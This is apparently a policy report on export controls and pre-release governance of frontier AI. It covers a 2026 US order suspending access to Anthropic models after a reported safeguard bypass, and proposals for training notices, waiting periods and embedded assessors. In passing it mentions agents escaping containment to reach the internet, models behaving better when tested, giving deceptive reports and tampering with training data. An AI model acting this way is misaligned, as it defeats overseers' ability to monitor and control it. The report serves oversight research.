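The importing country's capacity to judge was the least reliable part of the consent system. Governments left standing questions unanswered, and many that did ban a pesticide had not carried out the risk assessment the treaty expects. Basel requires less of importing governments because a shipment cannot proceed without their reply, and a ban on production or export requires nothing of them.

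Punishment depended almost entirely on the exporting country, since the treaties' committees can do little beyond offering advice and publicity. This is consistent with the finding that Rotterdam's effect appeared when exporters ratified. A company can also avoid punishment by producing in a country with weaker rules. A production ban is easier to check than an export ban because the factory stays in one place, but it still applies only in the country that passed it.

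## Export rules applied to AI models

The EU AI Act bans some AI systems, such as those that score people on their social behaviour and most that infer employees' emotions at work. The bans cover selling, supplying or using such a system in the Union. *The Real “Brussels Effect” and Responsible Global Use of AI* (Burns, 2024) points out that they do not stop a European company from selling the same system elsewhere. American officials, by contrast, have used export law to keep foreigners from getting a model that was legal in the United States.

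### European bans that stop at the border

Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, a statement made during the negotiations over the Act, calls the gap a "flagrant double-standard". It mentions that digital surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies became part of China's mass surveillance of Uyghurs, and that police used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem. These cases show that European companies have supplied such customers, but not how much of the trade the Act's bans would cover. Burns adds that this can't be measured reliably without export controls.

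The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened this gap by adding a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, while leaving the Act's scope unchanged. A company that sold a "nudification" app only for use outside the Union would therefore not break the new ban, though it might break other laws.

The European Parliament proposed a remedy in its June 2023 amendments, which would have applied the Act to anyone supplying a prohibited system outside the Union if the provider or distributor was located inside it. The proposal did not cover high-risk systems or general-purpose models, and the final Act omits it.

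One possible reason is the Act's legal basis. *AI act*, a copy of the Parliament's amendments, reproduces draft recitals that rely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. Export bans belong to trade policy, which has a separate legal basis. This can't be the whole explanation, because the EU can combine the two. Its 2024 regulation on forced labour relies on both, and bans products made with forced labour from being sold in the EU or exported.

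EU law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers some exports that market-based rules do not. Under Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, a national authority can require a licence for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that may contribute to internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must tell the authority. Sending software abroad electronically counts as an export, so the regulation can apply to a download.

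The product must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information or telecommunications systems. Software that secretly searches stored video for faces might qualify. A publicly known social scoring scheme probably would not, nor would a tool that openly tracks employees' emotions. A general-purpose model is even less likely to qualify, however well it performs surveillance, because its developer did not design it specially for that purpose.

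### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

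According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all its customers, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and public bodies in allied countries had no notice and no remedy under their contracts.

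Access changed as follows:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | General public, with a new safeguard | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes the second letter, dated 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change it "at any time". The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.

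The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Even then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still coordinating with officials on giving Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

### The dispute over the danger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

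Anthropic considered the finding minor. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep the reported capability from foreign attackers, who could have used other models. But Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and its comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers found. A more determined attacker might have got further with the same technique.

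Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers had a high opinion of safeguards it had found inadequate, although they may have formed that opinion only after the order.

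To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That explanation would not help another developer work out how to avoid a similar order.

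### The legal basis and the missing review

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

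The second ground is much narrower than the order. A risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence could justify licences for customers in China and for intermediaries likely to help them, but the order applied equally to customers elsewhere, such as a hospital in Canada. Is-informed letters usually concern specific trading partners, and Just Security notes that the department has often used them for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government could argue that a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade because remote users can hide who they are. However, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it feared.

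Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order cutting off all foreigners' access to Fable 5, and said none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so letting one Canadian hospital use the model could in principle have involved four departments.

Four members of Congress challenged this in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. An urgent threat can justify acting before a public consultation, but other departments could have reviewed the order soon after it took effect.

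Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a nurse in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question. The model runs on a company server, and only the text of the answer reaches Canada. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control here: the weights, the output and access to the running model.

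Weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. A control on weights would barely affect customers like the nurse, who never receive them, but it would affect the company's foreign staff through the deemed-export rule. If a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco received a copy of controlled weights, American law would probably treat this as an export to France, even though the file never left California. The rule does not treat US permanent residents as foreign. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worries the government.

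An individual answer from a model might also be an export. American rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could qualify. But most answers contain no such instructions, and the letter named the models themselves without specifying any controlled product that their answers would help someone make or use.

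BIS has long treated remote access as outside its export rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology does not count as a release of that technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

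The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival can copy much of what a model can do by training its own model on enough of the original's answers. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the object code that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same logic, the possibility of laborious copying should not turn every use of a model into an export. This is convincing for the nurse's question, but less so for a customer who sends millions of prompts to build a competitor. The department could have aimed a narrower control at such customers.

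The rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public, which was another possible defence for Fable 5. That exemption would not cover an unreleased model, so the government would have a stronger legal case for controlling its weights than it had for controlling public access to Fable 5.

No court ruled on the controls. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

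### What the order shows about control before release

The government had unusually good information in this case. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and afterwards it learned of Amazon's findings. An internal model might have no outside testers, so officials might not know there was anything to control.

Export law can work quickly once officials know about a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the order, whereas the Consumer Product Safety Commission took 14 months after banning Tris-treated pyjamas domestically to stop their export. The department can also send an is-informed letter about a product that is not on sale, so it could send one about a model that only its developer uses.

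Such a letter would do little about most dangers inside the company. It would exclude foreign staff, but their American colleagues could keep using the model to automate research or test its hacking skills with the safeguards off. An all-American team could have run the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Compliance would also be harder to verify. Everyone could see that Fable 5 had disappeared, but checking whether foreign employees had stopped using an internal model would require the company's access records.

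The threat of another letter may influence developers before release more than the letters themselves do. An executive order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow this process. Anthropic has promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Mayer Brown reports that another developer, at the government's request, limited the first release of its new models to a small group of trusted partners.

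This pressure mainly affects companies that want to sell their models. A developer that keeps a model to itself has no foreign customers to lose. However, losing its foreign researchers' help could still slow its work considerably.

### Rules on weights and remote computing power

The United States briefly had a general rule on exporting weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. The rule also sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under American arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and the rest faced caps on imported computing power.

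The rule could have covered a model before release, for instance if its developer copied the weights to a data centre abroad. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The regulations therefore still contained an unenforced control on weights during the dispute over Fable 5, while the department controlled access through a private letter.

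Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The November rule addresses this by requiring a licence to export such chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. A data centre that starts supplying such a customer later also needs a licence.

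This avoids much of the legal difficulty of the June order. The licence requirement applies to the chip, a physical product that someone ships, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to treat each remote session as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote computing without entirely overturning it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it for 60 days.

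Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers renting far less computing power than they would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

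The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole. A customer could try to stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running many copies of a finished model. The authorities would have to notice that the ten contracts served the same customer and check that the sites were not secretly linked.

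### Whom the controls protect

The Rotterdam and Basel conventions let an importing country refuse a hazard, whereas the American controls let the exporting country withhold something that the importing country may want very much. In June 2026, allied governments could not keep Fable 5 by consenting to its risks, because the order gave them no part in the decision.

This difference affects whether other countries will cooperate. A government that is warned about a dangerous pesticide has reason to help enforce the treaty, while one that loses access to a useful model has reason to look for another supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny access to GPS helped persuade Europe to build Galileo. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in *Lawfare* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that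 the United States should regulate it better at home.

Recent evidence suggests that export controls can delay access to the best capabilities, but it is uncertain for how long. Five weeks after the June order, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment that tested whether the model could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. A foreign attacker without access to American models would have been worse off, but could still have used a model that sometimes succeeded.

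### A worked example of consent for a frontier model

Export controls for AI could also protect the importing country. In a hypothetical example, which this report adapts from the procedures for chemicals and waste, a developer in Country A wants to supply a frontier model to Country B, which has no organisation able to evaluate AI.

1. **Listing.** The countries taking part agree in advance on which capabilities require consent. Listing models by name would be too slow, since Anthropic released the successors to Mythos Preview just 63 days after giving partners access to it. The countries could instead list any model that completes the simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts with its safeguards off. On the July results, this would cover the strongest closed models but not Kimi K3.
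2. **Notice.** On 1 March 2027, Country A's authority sends Country B the test results, any restrictions at home, the intended customers and the form of supply. The notice comes from the authority because the developer wants the sale. It describes weaknesses in the safeguards without including instructions for bypassing them.
3. **Decision.** Country B has 60 days, until 30 April, to consent, refuse or set conditions. It cannot repeat the tests, but it can ask a neighbour's evaluator to interpret the results, and it knows more than Country A about its own hospitals, police and courts. It might allow remote access for named hospitals for one year, and refuse access to the police.
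4. **Refusal.** If Country B refuses or does not reply, Country A must prevent the supply and punish a developer that goes ahead anyway.

Treating silence as a refusal protects a ministry that lacks the time or expertise to answer. It could also deprive hospitals of a useful tool because nobody opened the notice. A government under pressure might approve every notice without reading it. Help with evaluation would therefore matter more to Country B than a longer deadline.

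The procedure would work very differently depending on how the developer supplies the model:

| | Downloaded weights | Remote access | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | A named customer | A customer's account and location | Everywhere at once |
| Effect of a refusal | Prevents the first transfer | Blocks accounts in the country | None, unless it stops the release worldwide |
| Withdrawing consent later | Very hard to enforce | The developer can cut off access | Impossible in practice |
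| Main way round the rule | Copying the file to someone else | Hiding the user's location or reselling access | Downloading from another country |

For downloaded weights, the most important decision is whether to allow the first transfer. The Basel Convention can require an exporter to take back a shipment of waste, but returning a file does not prove that the customer has deleted every copy. If Country B consents to a transfer, people in Country C could also gain access to the model, even if Country C had refused it. Customs officers would not see the file cross either border, so an inspector would need the developer's transfer records and some way to monitor the customer's computers.

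Consent is easier to manage for remote access than for a chemical, because the developer can end the supply at any time. The problem that forced Anthropic to shut off access for everyone would be less serious, since Country B's refusal would depend on customers' location, not their nationality. The developer could check billing details and network addresses, which would stop most ordinary customers but not a determined user with a foreign account. An inspector in Country B could at least test the block by trying to buy access.

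Even a perfectly enforced refusal would protect Country B from only some harms. It could stop local police from using the model for surveillance, or local hospitals from relying on it for poor medical advice, but it could not stop a criminal in Country C from using the model to attack Country B's hospitals. Refusing might even leave Country B worse off, because its security staff would lose a tool that could help them find and fix weaknesses first. Pesticides usually cause harm near where they are used, so refusing to import them gives a country much better protection.

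With open release, there is no shipment for Country B to refuse. The rules could require every country's consent before a developer publishes the weights, but then any one country could block the release for all. If 190 countries each had an independent 2% chance of refusing, they would all agree only about 2% of the time (0.98^190). A majority vote would avoid the veto but would also override the countries that refused, and they could not keep the model out afterwards. American controls on strong encryption met the same difficulty in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. After publication, Country B can forbid its residents to use the weights, but it has to find the copies itself.

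## Proposed controls on training and internal use

European law already regulates one kind of research before any product is sold. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria with an added gene, and imposes duties that apply before laboratory work starts. The directive generally stops applying to a modified organism once it is lawfully on the market, so its scope is almost the reverse of a market-based rule's.

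A laboratory has to go through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses the planned work and assigns it to one of four classes, from negligible risk (class 1) to high risk (class 4). If the class is in doubt, the stricter safeguards apply unless the national authority accepts evidence for weaker ones.
2. It notifies the authority before using its premises for such work for the first time. Later class 1 work there needs no further notice.
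3. It gives a separate notice for class 2 work. In new premises, it can start after 45 days if the authority has not objected.
4. It gets written consent for class 3 or 4 work. The authority has 45 days to decide if it has already approved the premises for work at that level, and 90 days if it hasn't.
5. It applies the containment measures for the class, accepts inspections and reports any accident immediately.

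Under the directive, an accident includes any significant unintended release that could endanger health or the environment, even if nobody has been hurt. California and New York, by contrast, count loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. The directive lets a laboratory ask the authority to keep commercial details confidential, but not the location, the risk class, the containment measures or the foreseeable harm.

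The comparison with AI fails at the first step, which is assigning a class in advance. Biologists can usually do this by looking up whether the original organism causes disease and what the added gene does. Nobody can do it reliably for a frontier model, because its abilities become clear only during or after training. Containment also takes away more of an AI system's usefulness. A bacterium can do its whole job in a sealed vessel, but an AI research system needs to read the company's code and start experiments to be useful. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can also search for flaws in their containment, as OpenAI's agents in effect did in July 2026.

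### Notice before a large training run

The simplest control would copy the directive's second step by requiring a company to notify an authority before starting any training run it expects to exceed a threshold, such as California's 10^26 operations. The notice would give the expected computing power, the data centre, the dates, the security measures and the name of someone with authority to stop the run. The EU's Article 52 notice does part of this, but it may not cover a model the company intends to keep to itself.

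Runs of this size are hard to hide. If one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips (10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds)). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost some $900 million. Newer chips are faster, so a company would need fewer, but the supplier, the data centre's owner and the electricity company would still notice an order of this kind. An authority could compare their records with the notices it received.

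The threshold would need to fall over time. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after two years a company could match the result of a 10^26-operation run with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a ninth of the computation. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Distillation creates a similar gap if the authority counts only the student model's own training. Counting fine-tuning towards the total, as California does, at least prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one run into several smaller ones.

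A company could also do its next training run in another country. The law could discourage this by applying to any developer with staff, customers or assets in the regulating country, wherever it trains its models. It would still not apply to a foreign developer with none of these.

Trade secrecy is a fairly weak objection to requiring notice of a training run, because the notice doesn't need to describe the training method or the data. A rival could still use the run's date and size to estimate when to expect a new model, so the authority would have reason to delay publishing them.

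A notice is useful mainly because the regulator learns of a model without having to ask, which solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. It doesn't make a training run safe. A regulator would have learned from a notice that OpenAI's research model existed, but not that agents in training had reached the internet.

### Duties triggered by function or computing use

A notice at the start of training does not show when a company begins to rely on the finished model. Kwon and Casper suggest that what a system does should trigger duties. Their three possible criteria are whether it does consequential work that the organisation relies on, whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards.

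Access is easier to check than reliance. Reliance is a matter of degree, and a company can always say that its engineers could manage without the model. But someone has to give an AI agent's account permission before the agent can change production code or launch a training run, and the company's access-control system normally records this. A law could therefore start the duty when a model first receives any permission on a fixed list. An inspector could verify the date from the permission records, although a company might evade the rule by letting the agent work through an employee's account.

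The alternative is a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computation a company uses to run a model after training. Kwon and Casper think this limit would be harder to game. It would also restrict how much a company could use a model before meeting the full security requirements.

As an invented example, suppose the duty starts at 10^24 operations. A model with 200 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each step) needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), so a company would reach the threshold after 2.5 trillion tokens. If 3,000 employees each used 100 million tokens a day, mostly through agents, that would take just over eight days. A secretive team of 20 that used a billion tokens each per day would take 125 days. The count would be accurate in both cases, but the duty would apply to the small team much later, even though its use might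 worry a regulator more.

Using both triggers would reduce this problem. The duty could start when the model received a listed permission or passed the computing limit, whichever came first. It would then cover the small team from the day its agents could launch a training run.

Kwon and Casper also consider requiring new assessments after events such as a test result showing sophisticated deception, integration into a new high-stakes application or a pattern of worrying incidents. Event-based assessments suit models that change every week better than quarterly reviews do. But companies might train their models to pass the tests, and the list of dangerous capabilities would need regular updates.

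All of these triggers would work better if a regulator defined them. The California and New York laws instead leave each company to define "extensively". A regulator's definition would probably be cruder, and companies would complain, with some justification, that it covered harmless tools, but two companies doing the same thing would have the same duties.

The list of permissions would also exclude isolated safety experiments from the rule while still covering automated AI research. The rule would not apply to a model deliberately made to misbehave if it had none of the listed permissions and was below the computing limit, much as class 1 laboratory work can continue without further notification.

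Kwon and Casper argue that these duties should add little burden, because companies already have to meet similar requirements for the models they sell. This is persuasive for a model that the company will release anyway, since it would mostly be doing the same work a few weeks earlier. For a model that never leaves the company, nearly all the burden is new.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

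The most widely discussed proposal in late 2026 would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. In November, Amodei included such a speed limit among five principles for legislation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Patel adds that it could later become much longer.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The delay could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

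Other proposals differ in what they forbid and what has to happen during the wait:

- annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would bar almost all internal use of a new model, not only AI research, for a period that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90.
- AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that forecasts AI development, suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
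- Patel would require the model to have been available to the public for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor.
- Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research, with no fixed wait.

#### How long is long enough

A wait has two purposes, which call for different lengths. One is to leave time for testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. That is 28 calendar days, twice Anthropic's wait and nearly three times annawang's initial one. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. A 60-day wait would leave time for that kind of evaluation and for some of the fixes.

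The other purpose is to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Even a 60-day wait may not slow it much. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate as AI takes over research, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The longer delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

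These figures depend on a speculative forecast, but a simpler comparison supports the explanation. If capability rises by 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a 14-day wait keeps research about one point behind the newest model, a 60-day wait about five points and a nine-month wait about 22. Häggström, who thinks AI development should stop, calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities; six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

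The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed wait has a larger effect when progress is faster. If AI research speeds up, models improve more in nine months, so the models that companies are allowed to use fall further behind. A sceptic who expects slow progress can therefore accept the rule, expecting it to hold companies back only a little.

#### One model with several checkpoints

While training a model, a company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a particular stage, and staff may start using one while training continues. If the wait begins "after training", the company decides when training has ended.

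annawang avoids this by starting the clock with a filing. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and sends it to an auditor. Staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. Training may continue, because further training of a checkpoint's own weights does not count as internal use.

Take a hypothetical model, B, that is much more capable than the company's previous model, A:

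| Checkpoint of B | Hash filed | First general internal use, 10-day wait | First general internal use, 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, partway through training | 1 March 2027 | 11 March | 30 May |
| B2, after the main training | 15 March | 25 March | 13 June |
| B3, the final version | 5 April | 15 April | 4 July |

With a 10-day wait, staff can start using B1 for research while B2 is still in training. They can switch to each new checkpoint soon after it appears, so the rule barely slows them. With a 90-day wait, they have to keep using A until 30 May, 55 days after the company finished B3.

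Any change to the weights produces a different hash. If staff find a fault in B3 on 16 April and correct it with more training that day, the corrected version has to wait until 26 April. Perversely, the company can keep using the faulty version in the meantime. annawang allows an auditor to approve early use of one named checkpoint, but only in an emergency and to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage.

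A series of small improvements will eventually trigger the rule, because the whole family is covered once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Suppose "substantially" means five points on a capability index and B3, the last model to complete its wait, scores 100. A new model, C, that scores 103 would not have to wait. If its successor, D, scored 106, it would be covered despite being only three points above C, because C never completed a wait and D would be compared with B3. The developer makes the initial judgement about coverage and faces a penalty if it is wrong.

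annawang considered blocking further training as well, and rejected it for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped their work. And better training methods would accumulate during the delay, so the next run could bring a larger jump.

More seriously, the scheme sets a minimum period for tests but no standard that a model must pass. If testers found on 5 March that B1 gave deceptive reports of its work, the 10-day rule alone would still let staff use it on 11 March. The directive on micro-organisms avoids this for risky work by requiring consent.

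The exception for training is also risky. Late in training, a model practises on realistic tasks, and nothing prevents a company from choosing tasks whose results it needs. An auditor would have to check what happened to the code the model wrote in training.

#### Checking what the model is used for

An auditor can easily compute the hash, or fingerprint, of the weights running on a company's server and look up when the company filed it. The hash stays the same if the company moves the weights to a foreign subsidiary, so an auditor who can inspect the subsidiary's servers can still identify them. The hash doesn't show which tools or permissions the model has, though, and the same weights can do much more once a company connects them to new systems.

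Amodei's version is harder to check because a company could use the new model for its products from the first day but not for research on future models, and the same engineers and code may serve both. The AI Futures Project accepts that auditors would have to look at a model's activity and decide what counts as AI research, but it thinks this is feasible with some practice.

Safety research is the hardest case because researchers want to use the newest model, whose faults matter most, but much of their work also improves capabilities. In a related suggestion for dividing up computing power, the group would require companies to publish the code and results of any work they count as safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be giving that research to its competitors. The disadvantage is that researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's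 production code, which would make their results less useful.

A strict ban on internal use could also hide problems like those that appeared in Mythos Preview only once staff were working with it. Under annawang's rule, testers would have to simulate that work. Amodei's narrower ban would let staff watch the model do ordinary work before it worked on its successor. This seems better for finding faults, although it is harder to audit.

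#### Whether to require public release

Patel's condition would let outsiders test a model before it is used to develop the next one. He expects the condition to help researchers find alignment problems, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and prevent the leading company from accumulating power in private.

In his example, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so the research use could have begun on 7 September at the earliest, 195 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The government's export order took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and if those days had not counted, the earliest date would have been 26 September. The rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to release a public version sooner.

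The main objection is that this incentive would lead companies to rush out models that help people build weapons or attack computers. Patel answers that companies should still take the time to build safeguards, and that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous in charge of building its successor. He considers the problems a company must solve before public release a subset of those it must solve before using the model to build the next one.

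The risks of using a model internally only partly overlap with the risks of releasing it. A company can vet its research staff, but the public includes people who want to build a biological weapon. A model might therefore be unsafe to release because it would help them, even if it has no tendency to sabotage its developers. A model with filters that block questions about pathogens might be safe to release but still dangerous inside the company, because those filters don't stop it from tampering with training data.

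The public might also be testing a different version from the one used internally. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up. Ninety days of public use would then provide little evidence about how the less restricted internal version behaves when doing such research.

AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* favours public release first, at least for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. It argues that a misaligned system inside the company could pass its goals on to every later model, so intervening at public release may be too late. Rules that delay only release, including pre-release assessments under the EU's and California's laws, could make this problem worse by widening the gap between internal and public models. The group concedes that delay probably reduces misuse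 in the short term, and that faster research by competitors may be the biggest drawback of early release.

Requiring companies to release their models is easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But it could force the release of a dangerous model. A safer rule would let a company give access to independent testers instead of the public when it can show a specific danger of misuse. The AI Futures Project would consider this second best, since it thinks access for a few partners misses most of the benefits.

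### Assessors inside the company

Most of these controls depend on someone who can see what happens inside the company. Companies have usually given outside testers the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier. The tests also can't show whether a company monitors all its agents or how it responds to an alert. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

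Embedded assessors would have access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues published in September 2026, recommends starting with three areas:

- how the company monitors its internal agents,
- which permissions and security controls apply to them,
- how well the models are aligned with their developers' intentions.

The assessment should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns. Continuous access would let assessors notice the many small changes made between formal reviews, such as giving a model new tools, without waiting for the next summary.

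This arrangement also partly protects trade secrets. If assessors work on the company's own machines, sensitive files can stay there, and GovAI considers this more secure than other ways of giving outsiders the same depth of access. The assessors could still leak what they learned or later join a competitor. Vetting them and limiting their future employment would reduce that risk but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

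Leading companies committed to embedded assessment in September 2026, and according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the commitments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo wants assessors to test specific safety claims the developer makes. A claim such as "our monitor covers every internal agent" is testable because a single unmonitored agent would disprove it.

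A dispute at OpenAI shows how much an independent audit depends on its terms. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI chose Apollo and three other organisations in November, and that six Apollo staff were to spend four months inside the company. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

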